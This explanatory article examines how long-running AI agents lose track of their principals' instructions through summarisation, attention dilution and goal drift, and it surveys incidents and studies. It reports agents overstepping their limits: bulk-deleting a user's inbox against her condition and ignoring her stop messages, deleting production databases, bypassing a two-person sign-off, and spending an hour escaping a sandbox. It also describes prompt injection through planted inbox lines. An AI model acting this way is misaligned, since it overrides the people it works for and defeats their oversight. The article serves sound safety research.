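# Principal context degradation: how long-running AI agents lose track of who authorised their work

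## What does it mean for an agent to know who authorised its task?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands, send messages and work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Its authority comes from a principal, a person or organisation whose instructions it should act on, usually its user or the company that deployed it. The agent's principal context is all the information available to it about who authorised the task, what they allowed and what they forbade. In a short exchange, that may be one sentence near the top of the conversation. When the agent works for hours, hands parts of the job to other agents or carries notes from one session to the next, this information can become lost, distorted or outdated. Principal context degradation is a name for this problem, though not an established one; papers cover parts of it under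 names such as governance decay, authorization continuity and goal drift.

### The inbox incident of February 2026

Early in 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and directing it by chat. She had tried it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she then directed it to her real inbox while it was archiving old mail from some other accounts. She told it to go through that inbox as well and propose what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts of 23 February, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog.

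The agent started deleting emails. Yue's screenshot shows a run of mail commands with comments such as "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". She asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands until she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand. When she asked afterwards whether it remembered her rule, the agent replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. It added that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails".

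The usual figure is more than 200 emails. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 publicly reported agent failures, write that the agent irreversibly deleted that many. Their claim is stronger than the agent's own message, since people can normally recover mail from a trash folder or an archive. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, and other retellings went further. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a speaker at Mobile World Congress who told the audience that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox.

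These events appear in the screenshots or in Yue's direct account, but their cause is less certain. Yue thought her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces older conversation with a summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process. This is plausible because the same workflow had worked on a toy inbox, and size was the obvious difference. But she did not present it as the full explanation. When another user suggested that standing instructions to "be proactive" might be to blame, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand, and added, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet," as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Tom's Hardware offers a slightly different reading, in which the instruction survived in a vaguer form.

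The agent's "Yes, I remember" does little to decide between these. Yue's question restated the rule, so a model could agree with her whether or not the rule had been in its context when it was trashing mail. The summary itself would settle the matter, but her posts do not include it. Some later accounts omit this doubt. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, a column by an employee of the AI vendor Kore.ai, states as fact that the agent had forgotten the instruction.

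Compaction also doesn't explain the ignored stop messages, which were seconds or minutes old. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports that the stop command was lost in compaction, which Yue never claimed. More likely, the software did not yet recognise her wording as a command to stop. OpenClaw's release notes for a test version numbered 24 February add "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to the phrases that halt a run, so they probably had no special effect when Yue typed them, although commenters told her that a plain "stop" would have worked. Wang and colleagues classify the case as a failed intervention because she could not regain control. The earlier failure, in which the agent went from suggesting to deleting, is the one that concerns her authority over the task.

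### What the agent had to go on

Yue was the only principal here because she had set the agent up herself. A company's email assistant would answer to the company as well as to the employee using it. She gave the agent a grant, a permission with a scope, conditions and a duration. The scope was reading one inbox and proposing actions, and the condition was that anything more needed her approval. Her instruction "don't action until I tell you to" is a side constraint, a standing instruction on how a task may be done. An agent can complete a task without following its side constraints, so an agent that has lost this one still produces a tidy inbox, and no one can tell from the inbox that a condition was missing.

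The model only reads and produces text, so it reaches the mail through OpenClaw, which is a harness, the software that runs the model's tools, stores its history and assembles what it reads at each step. Everything OpenClaw assembles has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read at once, and Yue's one sentence shared that space with whatever the mail searches returned. According to *Compaction*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, when the space runs short the harness summarises older turns into a compact entry and keeps recent messages intact. The full history stays on disk, but from the next turn the model reads the summary in place of the older turns. An instruction that the user gave only once, early on, is likely to end up in the summarised part.

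Persistent memory works around this by having the harness keep notes outside the conversation and supply them again later. Cloudflare's developer documentation describes putting stored instructions and facts into the system prompt, the text a model receives ahead of the conversation. OpenClaw uses memory files, and according to its documentation, the harness reminds the agent to save important notes before compacting. Whether a rule survives then depends partly on the model writing it down. In Yue's case, the agent reported writing a new rule in a file called MEMORY.md after the damage. That rule forbids autonomous bulk operations on "email, messages, calendar, or anything external", while Yue's instruction had covered one inbox. The broader rule may well be what she wanted, but the agent composed it, so a later session that reads it as hers would be slightly wrong about who set it.

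Subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, add a further complication. Shortly before the incident, OpenClaw version 2026.2.15 had introduced subagents that could start their own subagents. Yue's account doesn't mention any subagents. But if her agent had delegated the job with a note such as "clear old mail from this account", the subagent would have received a clear task without her condition.

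### Consent, recorded permission and working assumption

We can now distinguish what the principal consented to, what the system records as permitted, and what the agent treats as permitted. Yue consented to suggestions. The system also allowed trashing. The trash commands ran, so the access she had given the software evidently covered them, and no component held them for her approval. The agent acted as though it was allowed to clear old mail. Yue's condition existed only as a sentence in a chat. The student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) also notes that Yue had specified what she wanted, but the interface did not treat her constraint as durable.

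Wang and colleagues collected incidents in which the three diverge in other combinations. A coding agent on a routine job for a company called PocketOS used an access token that somebody had issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed it to delete production data, and the agent deleted the live database and its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. The system permitted this, but nobody had consented to it. At Amazon, the coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned a bug. This let it bypass a rule that two people must sign off on production changes, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for roughly 13 hours. People can also withdraw consent while the system's permissions stay the same. Microsoft Copilot kept returning cached content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted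 them. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. The payment system worked as designed, but Operator wrongly treated a request for information as permission to buy.

Huang argues that the gap is so common because people and systems describe permission in different units. Users authorise tasks in ordinary language, while systems set permissions for each operation, specifying which commands may run and which need confirmation. The harm shows up in outcomes, which result from many operations. Someone could read forty-seven user approvals in a log and still not know what outcome they would produce. Huang draws on a handful of cases, but the explanation fits them well. It implies that an agent can do something its principal never agreed to even when every operation was permitted and logged.

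An agent knows who authorised its task, in the sense that matters here, if the information available to it when it acts is enough to tell what the principal allowed from what she forbade, and if its actions change when that information changes. This definition doesn't require a theory of machine minds. Yue's agent might have met the first condition and failed the second, or failed both. We can't tell which from her screenshots, but a laboratory version of the inbox task can separate the two cases, because the experimenter controls what the model reads.

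### Five ways the link can fail

The connection between a principal's decision and an agent's action can break in at least five places. The examples below are variations on Yue's task, and only the example of the lost instruction comes from her own account of what happened.

- The instruction is present but carries less weight. Her condition is still in the context window, far above the latest search results, and the agent trashes mail anyway.
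- The instruction disappears. The summary that replaces the early conversation reads "user wants old mail archived or deleted" and omits the condition.
- The system credits words to the wrong speaker. A message in the inbox contains the line "go ahead and delete everything before the 15th", and the agent acts as if Yue had typed it. When an attacker plants such a line on purpose, the technique is called prompt injection, and readers quoted by Tom's Hardware warned Yue about it.
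- One component passes on an unchecked claim as settled. The main agent starts a subagent with the note "Yue has approved this list" when nobody has asked her, and the subagent proceeds.
- A grant that was once valid no longer fits. Yue approves deleting everything from a certain sender, the sender later begins to email her invoices, and the agent still relies on the approval. A change to the agent itself, such as a new model working under the old permission, can cause the same mismatch.

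Published incident counts give only a rough idea of how common these are. Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 cases into 12 overlapping categories. The largest, with 261 cases, is "boundary violation", where an agent does more than its user understood they had delegated. This category is broad enough to include an image tool that altered a student's racial appearance when she asked for a more professional headshot. "Overextension of delegated authority", with 44 cases, is a closer match to the outdated grant. The counts cover what journalists and the public reported, so they don't measure frequency in ordinary use. They also don't show whether an instruction was missing from the text the model was reading or was still there but had less influence, because incident reports rarely include that exact text.

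The distinction matters for what a better model could fix. *Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026), a position paper on long-running agents, illustrates this with an example. A harness gives the model a stored instruction, "email the vendor after confirming approval." In one history the approval is current. In another, someone superseded it after the last session. If the harness omits the source, the date and the fact that the approval was superseded, the model reads the same text in both cases and must behave the same way. Suppose no single action is safe in both histories, and let p₁ and p₂ be the agent's chances of acting safely in each. Because its input is identical, p₁ + p₂ can be at most 1. An agent that acts safely in the first history 95% of the time can do so in the second at most 5% of the time, however capable it is.

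Often some action is safe in both histories, such as asking the user. A model that requested fresh confirmation before every bulk deletion would have spared Yue's inbox even with her sentence gone, though it would have interrupted her more often. Shen's argument is therefore strongest where asking is impractical, or where nothing in the text suggests that anything is missing, as in a summary that reads "user wants old mail archived or deleted". By contrast, if her condition was still in the context but the model gave more weight to other text, a better-trained model could in principle have obeyed it without any change to the harness.

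### Neighbouring problems

Language models make more mistakes of every kind when they have a great deal to read. The failure in the Yue case overlaps with this problem, but either can occur without the other. An agent may misjudge which newsletters are worth keeping while still waiting for approval, or recall every message accurately but forget that it was supposed to wait. If it loses a fact about the inbox, it can search the inbox again, but it can't recover the condition that way because the condition existed only in what Yue wrote to the agent. Later work also tends to reveal that a fact is missing, whereas an agent that has forgotten a prohibition can't distinguish its situation from one in which it has permission.

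Goal drift is more closely related, though authors use the term differently. Wang and colleagues use it for decisions that move away from a fixed objective, as when Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop and customers talked it into giving away goods and setting prices to zero until the shop went broke. Shen's use covers goals that have expired or that later information contradicts. Only Shen's version is directly about authority, since it concerns whether the principal still wants the task done.

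Principal context degradation is hardest to distinguish from plain disobedience, in which an agent keeps track of its limits and breaks them anyway. Several agents, including Yue's, have produced what read like confessions. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a company founder's production database during an explicit freeze and then reported having done so without permission. But a model writes such a statement after the event, often with the rule freshly restated in the question, so the statement is weak evidence of what the model was working from at the time. A more informative test is to give the same model the same rule and the same tempting task in a new, short session. If it complies there and breaks the rule only late in a long session, something about the length or handling of the session has weakened the instruction, even if the words never left the context window. If it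 breaks the rule in the short session too, the fault lies with the model's training or with the way the user phrased the rule.

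## Does an instruction lose force in a long session even when it is still in view?

Some models stop following an instruction as a session gets longer, while others keep following the same kind of rule for tens of thousands of tokens (words and word fragments). In the experiments below, the original instruction stays in the text the model reads, so deletion can't explain the failures.

Researchers studied this question in chatbots before they studied it in agents. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". At each round they replaced the latest message with a test question, and a short program scored whether the answer still followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt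 markedly less within eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

### Why a visible instruction could lose weight

For each token a model generates, components called attention heads assign a weight to every earlier token, and each head's weights add up to 1. An instruction's share of a head's weights is π(t) = Σ αₜ,ᵢ, summed over the instruction's tokens, where αₜ,ᵢ is the weight on token i when the text is t tokens long. If a head spread its weights evenly, a 200-token instruction would get 10% of them in a 2,000-token session and 0.5% in a 40,000-token one.

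Real attention heads don't spread their weights evenly. Li and colleagues tracked one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations and found that the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost flat within a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If attention were diluted evenly, the decline would have been smooth, so the arrival of another speaker's text seems to matter too. Li and colleagues only hypothesise that falling attention leads to falling obedience. Their method for raising attention to the system prompt gives this some support, since it traded off stability against general performance better than two alternatives. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes a related failure, binding drift, in which a goal and its object are both in the context but the model loses the connection between them. For instance, Yue's condition and her list of old emails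 could both have been in view without the model applying the condition to the emails.

An instruction's position also matters. Models use information in the middle of a long input less reliably than information near either end, and *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) extends this from looking up facts to following rules. A system prompt should benefit because it stays at the start, but a condition that the user types while the agent is working, as Yue did, ends up in the middle as results accumulate after it. This happens quickly in agents. In the robot tasks of *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), tens of thousands of tokens have built up by the time the arm nears the obstacle it must avoid.

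The text immediately before an agent's next move is often tool output, which may suggest an action. For example, a README file may explain how to submit work, or a code comment may warn about a security hole. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) used code comments to pressure agents to break their instructions. Violations tended to rise over time, mostly under such pressure, and agents gave up a rule more readily when it conflicted with security or privacy. The study covers three models and three pairs of values. Its causal analysis is limited, so we can't tell from it whether the comments worked because they were recent or because they were persuasive.

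Models also continue patterns in their own earlier output, so one breach of a rule becomes an example for the next reply. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports this effect for ordinary mistakes. Gemma3 12B kept working correctly for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, which the paper attributes to the model seeing fewer of its past errors. That task needed nothing from the older turns, but hiding them from an agent would also hide any standing instruction they contained.

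### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with an agent that manages a portfolio for a fictional firm. Its system prompt sets a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. The agent then receives news stories and stakeholder emails in favour of the opposite goal, profit, but no order to change goals. The drift score is φ_b − φ_e, where φ_b is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when undisturbed, and φ_e is the same share under test. A fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

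Four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when a plainly worded prompt assigned them profit as the goal. A more forceful prompt that described profit as the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every model.

Agents had more trouble when the system prompt told them to pursue profit until they met a set condition, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some of which included more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking before it. Across models, agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy new ones they shouldn't have.

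Arike and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of distance from the instruction from the agent's imitation of its earlier turns. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with one repeated token, at the same total length, and drift fell sharply in almost every case. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's turns with random strings, drift rose with the number of such turns. This points to imitation, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant and they call the evidence only suggestive. A single repeated token is also easy to ignore, so a long stretch of meaningful text might still cause drift.

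Newer models do much better on the original task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B through 30 steps of the same pressure and saw almost no drift. They then gave each model the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had it continue for 10 steps with the system goal unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only the two GPT-5 models held to it consistently, and only GPT-5.1 also did so in the longest goal-switching test.

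These results support the imitation explanation more strongly than the random-string test does, since the same models had kept to the goal when given their own histories. The results also depend on the setting. When Menon and colleagues moved the experiment to an emergency room, where the agent sorts a queue of patients, most models recovered from the inherited history. Unclear wording also caused part of the drift in the trading task, at least for GPT-5-mini. That model kept to the goal consistently once the prompt made clear that existing holdings counted towards the budget.

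### Prohibitions in a debugging session

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested plain rules in an ordinary session, without a competing goal. An agent investigates a server fault. At turn 2 it reads a policy file with eight formatting rules, three requiring something and five forbidding something. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asks for a detailed incident report, and a program checks the report against all eight rules. The study ran 4,416 trials on 12 models but has results for each rule from only four of them.

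Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest decline. The table gives the percentage of its reports that followed each of four rules, with 30 trials at each depth and no extra material in the context.

| Turn of the report | Include the incident number | No bullet points | No code blocks | Never use "however" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 53 | 93 | 90 |
| 13 | 100 | 37 | 73 | 97 |
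| 16 | 100 | 33 | 77 | 97 |
| 20 | 100 | 27 | 80 | 93 |
| 25 | 100 | 20 | 53 | 100 |

The table shows that some prohibitions decay, which is narrower than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. The ban on bullet points lost most of its force and the ban on code blocks lost about half, but the ban on "however" held, and compliance with the two prohibitions not shown stayed at 87% or above. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule also fell, from 60% to 10%, but it did badly on a requirement too, ending its report with a specified tag in only 23% to 47% of trials, depending on depth. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule twice in 363 trials.

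Even so, the large gap in compliance between the incident-number rule and the bullet-point rule matters for oversight, because someone who checked only that each report carried its incident number would have seen nothing wrong at turn 25. Safety rules for agents are mostly prohibitions, but nobody has shown that "never reveal a password" fades as fast as a formatting rule. Gamage names testing this as the next experiment.

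Gamage favours attention dilution as an explanation, but only as a hypothesis, because commercial models don't expose their attention weights. Imitation would also fit the results, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. A report that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy, whereas a report without bullet points doesn't show that they were forbidden. Once a report does contain a bulleted list, the model can copy that too.

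Coding agents show a milder version of the effect. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), each additional function an agent wrote in a session was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of following the tested instruction. The decline was uneven, and the researchers noticed it only after looking at the data. After the first omission, agents still complied 55% of the time, so the instruction still had some influence.

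### More steps or more text?

Longer sessions contain both more steps and more text, and most experiments increase the two together. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate their effects using nine models and 10,664 recorded runs. In three of the four task types, the agent receives a series of operations, such as payments between accounts, and must report the final state. In the fourth, the agent uses tool calls to follow a chain of nodes, and must inspect each node to find the next.

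Mittal starts from a model in which an agent gets each step right with probability r, independently of the other steps, and so completes H steps with probability r^H. At r = 0.95 that is 66% for 8 steps and 19% for 32. This exponential curve fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The decline was steepest on the node chain, where Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at 4 steps, 87% of the time at 8 and 13% at 16. No model exceeded 33% at 16 steps, although two of the nine had already done poorly at 2.

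To separate steps from text, Mittal presented the same operations in three ways:

- one per turn, with the full history in view
- one per turn, with a shortened history and a carried-over record of the current state
- all together in a single prompt

Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history, 50% with the shortened one and 33% in the single prompt (drops in log-odds of 0.44, 0.69 and 0.40). The shortened history was significantly worse than the full one (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶). Success in the single prompt started lower but fell at about the same rate as with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context.

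The results show that cutting an agent's history can hurt its performance, but they don't rule out harm from a long history. Shortening the history also removed the agent's own earlier working, which it may have needed. In the other two versions, the text still grew with the number of operations.

The paper projects 42% success at 8 steps from a mean per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Averaging separate curves for each model and task might give a figure nearer 42%, because a few very reliable combinations would raise the average. The steps also weren't independent, since average accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third.

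Gamage's data seem to point the other way. Across 4,004 trials, the amount of text predicted rule-breaking, and adding the turn number did not improve the prediction (p = 0.78). The type of text also mattered. Adding about 10,000 tokens of cloud-computing tool descriptions raised failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, while neutral padding of similar length reproduced 38% of the effect in Gemini and none in Llama. In Mistral Large 3, the tool descriptions lowered compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5, but by turn 25 compliance was 20% with or without them.

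The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. Mittal counts a run as a failure when the final answer is wrong, which bad arithmetic can cause even when the agent obeys every instruction. Gamage scores whether one reply follows a rule, not the quality of the investigation.

Mittal's law still matters for permissions. If an agent respects "delete nothing until I confirm" at 99% of the steps where deletion is tempting, and this rate never falls, the chance of at least one breach over 200 such steps is about 87%. A breach late in a long session is therefore weak evidence that the instruction had lost force. Showing that it had would require a rate of compliance per opportunity that falls as the session goes on. Gamage's figures for Mistral come close to showing this, but they aren't adjusted for the length of each report, and a longer report has more room for a stray bullet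 point.

### Where visible rules hold

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found no violations in any of seven models while the rule was in view, including in one check with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. That is short for an agent, but longer contexts don't consistently go with more violations. Mistral Large 3 broke the bullet-point rule in 27% of trials when its context averaged about 2,600 tokens, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal in the trading task beyond 100,000 tokens.

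The kind of task probably explains more. Chen's agents receive a request that directly conflicts with the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer when policy forbids external email. The request itself reminds the agent of the rule, which applies to a single decision. A ban on bullet points has to hold back a habit that can surface anywhere in a long report, and nothing in the request for the report reminds the agent of the ban. Yue's inbox case shares features of both. Each trash command conflicted with her condition, but the pressure to continue came from the job itself, and no new message raised the question of permission.

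Models differ widely even on the same tasks, as Gemma and Mistral do. The goal-drift experiments tested no models newer than 2025, and Chen tested newer models only on short contexts, so these results don't establish how the strongest current models behave over a full day's work.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work unaided for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model after it took actions nobody had wanted. The post reports that OpenAI's models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is one complete run), and that training them to remember instructions produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. It gives no figures or cause, and it doesn't say whether the forgotten instructions were still in the context, so some of them may have been deleted. The benefit from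 training suggests that at least part of the problem was in the model, although training could also teach a model to write better notes for itself.

### Losing a rule and losing its author

Nearly all the experiments above measure obedience, which isn't enough to tell whether an agent has lost track of who set a rule. An agent can break a rule while still knowing who set it, or follow one after losing track of its source.

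One incident in OpenAI's post shows the difficulty. The long-running model was working on a public benchmark, and the people running it had instructed it to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the benchmark's documentation, which directed participants to submit results on GitHub. To do so, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (the restricted environment meant to block such access). It may have forgotten the instruction, misjudged which source had authority, or disregarded the instruction in order to finish the task as documented. OpenAI presents the case as an example of persistence and doesn't say which explanation is correct.

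Menon and colleagues come closest to testing authority directly. They gave models one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message immediately afterwards, with no other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, yet was among the models most prone to drift when given an inherited history. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, yet resisted drift better in several of the other tests. Which source a model favoured in an open conflict therefore poorly predicted whether it would keep to its goal later.

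In another test, the researchers replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, as a principal might revise an order. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued to pursue the old goal, even though the new one was in view and the old one appeared only in the record of their own actions. The models may not have detected the change, or may have given more weight to their past actions than to the new text.

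Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end of a run to state its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong one, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. But they didn't ask who had set the goal or who could change it. In Gamage's study, the rules were in a file the agent had opened, under a heading that described them as organisational policy that no later user instruction could override. The scoring can't show whether any model took that claim of authority seriously. An agent that followed the rules but had lost track of where they came from would have scored perfectly. Its mistake would appear only when someone without the authority to change a rule told it that the rule no longer applied.

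## What is lost when the history is summarised?

When a harness summarises an agent's history, an instruction can disappear from the text the model reads. Three studies from 2026 measure how often this happens. They find that summaries usually keep the task but often omit the conditions on it, though their findings differ on how many rules agents break as a result.

### One compaction, step by step

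*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Yue's inbox incident as an experiment. (A different group collected the 695 incidents.) In one run, the user asked an email agent to go through several hundred messages and suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent paged through the mailbox, and the text of every email it listed stayed in its history.

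The harness counts tokens and starts a compaction when the total passes a limit, in this case 100,000. Most harnesses wait until the context window is 90% to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

Next, the harness sends the history to the compactor (the model and prompt used to write the summary). The model is often the same one doing the task. In its standard prompt, Anthropic asks for a summary that will "provide continuity", with anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention rules. OpenClaw's prompt, borrowed from an agent called Pi, has fixed headings for the summary, including "Constraints & Preferences".

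In tests by Wang and colleagues, histories of 100,000 tokens became summaries of roughly 350 to 860 tokens. Histories a tenth as long produced summaries of almost the same size, so a longer session leaves less room in the summary for each instruction.

The agent then resumes with its system prompt, the summary and a message such as "Keep going." In the run described above, the summary omitted the user's condition. It described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten of them.

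Some harnesses restore other material alongside the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reloads the project's main instruction file after a compaction and re-reads up to five recently modified files, according to its documentation. Rules that apply only to certain file paths enter the history when the agent opens a matching file, so Claude Code summarises them with everything else. Whether a project rule is reloaded or summarised can therefore depend on where someone stored it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, restores its initial context.

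Each later compaction usually starts from the previous summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) lists Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the agents that work this way. If a summary omits a condition, later summaries will lack it too unless the user repeats it or the harness supplies it.

### Why the goal survives and its conditions don't

An agent must know its task to continue, but it can carry on without knowing the task's limits. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue, and that it needs the rules only to continue correctly. The work also gives evidence of the goal, since every search and half-finished file relates to it, but it contains no trace of a prohibition that the agent has obeyed so far.

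*Context Compaction Theory* points out that the compactor finishes its summary before the next request arrives, so it can't choose what to keep based on that request. For example, a ban on emailing outsiders looks irrelevant while the agent is reading files, so the summary leaves it out, and the agent no longer has the rule when somebody asks it to email an outside lawyer.

Selection does not seem to be the whole explanation, because most constraints were still lost when the compactor was told to keep them. Wang and colleagues added such an instruction to Anthropic's prompt and tested it on long chat histories. The share of constraints that survived rose from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3-30B.

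The compactor may also miss a single sentence in a very long text. Wang's group put the same constraints at different points in 100,000-token histories of agents using tools. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, 36% of the constraints survived when they were in the first user message, 57% when they were in the middle and 80% when they were in the latest user message. Halving the history raised the first figure to 59% and the second to 70%, but barely changed the third. Since the request for a summary comes after the history, distance from that request seems to matter. The shorter history also left less to summarise, but that alone would have raised the third figure too.

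The start of a long input is a good position for looking up facts, but here it was the worst. This is bad for users because they tend to state their conditions at the start, along with the task.

### How often constraints survive

The full inbox experiment used a mailbox of 460 emails, and gpt-oss-120b ran both the agent and the compactor. The agent deleted no mail before compaction in any session, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. When the user's first message after compaction restated the approval condition, this fell to 13 of 100.

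These hundred sessions came from only 20 runs, because the researchers continued each summary with five different phrases, such as "Continue." and "Go on." The zero before compaction is therefore based on too few runs to rule out an occasional early deletion. The comparison between 30 and 13 is more reliable, since both sets of sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes and differed only in the restated condition.

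Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary had lost the condition (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary had kept it (8%). But a perfect summary would not have prevented every deletion, since 13 failures came after a reminder. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool.

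The researchers then built a broader test, ConPACT, from 15 constraints and 50 long histories in each of three settings. Some constraints concern permission, such as showing a message to the user before sending it, and others concern style or units of measurement. The constraint appears in the first user message, and the researchers used another model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether a reader could recover it from the compacted text. Its judgments matched a human's on all 50 examples checked.

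The eight compaction methods preserved 17% of constraints on average. Two of them write no summary. One keeps only the last five turns and the other removes words it scores as unimportant, and both lost almost all the constraints. The six methods that write summaries preserved 23% on average, and the table gives the percentage for each.

| Model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
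| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The results vary too much for 17% to serve as a general rate. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini, which was tested on longer histories and in fewer trials, kept nearly everything in one setting and almost nothing in another. The chat histories are also artificial, since each one joins about 128 separate conversations. A compactor might reasonably assume that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applied, although the constraints began with "For the rest of this session."

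The length of the history strongly affected how many constraints survived. In tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, the better compactors kept about 90% of constraints, and retention fell as the histories grew. Wording had a smaller effect. With gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt, a constraint survived 9% of the time when stated alone, 22% when labelled as important, 19% when said to apply to the whole session, and 24% with both additions. Repeating a constraint also helped, with most of the gain coming from the first ten repetitions.

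Constraints that people had written for their own purposes survived more often than planted ones, though most were still lost. The researchers took 126 such constraints from GitHub issues and paired them with the coding sessions that resolved those issues. The six methods they tried kept about 20% on average, compared with about 6% of planted constraints, and none kept more than 28.6%. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because some agents had repeated the constraint while working.

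To see how the loss affects behaviour, the group let gpt-oss-120b answer freely or call tools in situations covered by six of the constraints. It complied 73% of the time with the full history and 32% after compaction, compared with 28% when it never received the constraint. When the researchers placed the constraint after the summary, compliance rose to 99.7%. These rates exclude replies too unclear to judge. An instruction can also lose force without being deleted, since the model complied less often with the full history than with a short context that ended with the rule.

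### From a missing rule to a broken one

Every scenario in Chen's *Governance Decay* ends with a request that the agent's earlier instructions forbid, so forgetting the rule is bound to matter. A program then checks whether the agent's tool call breaks the rule, for example by looking for a recipient outside the company.

The study covers seven models and 1,323 episodes. Of these, 189 test ordinary compaction and another 189 test the same requests with the full history. Violations rose from 0% with the full history to 30% after compaction. The rate was 47% when no rule was stated, so compaction undid well over half of the rule's effect. After compaction, the rate was 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek's rate was higher than its 37% with no rule, and Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. However,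 the difference is 16 runs against 10, out of 27 each, which could easily be chance.

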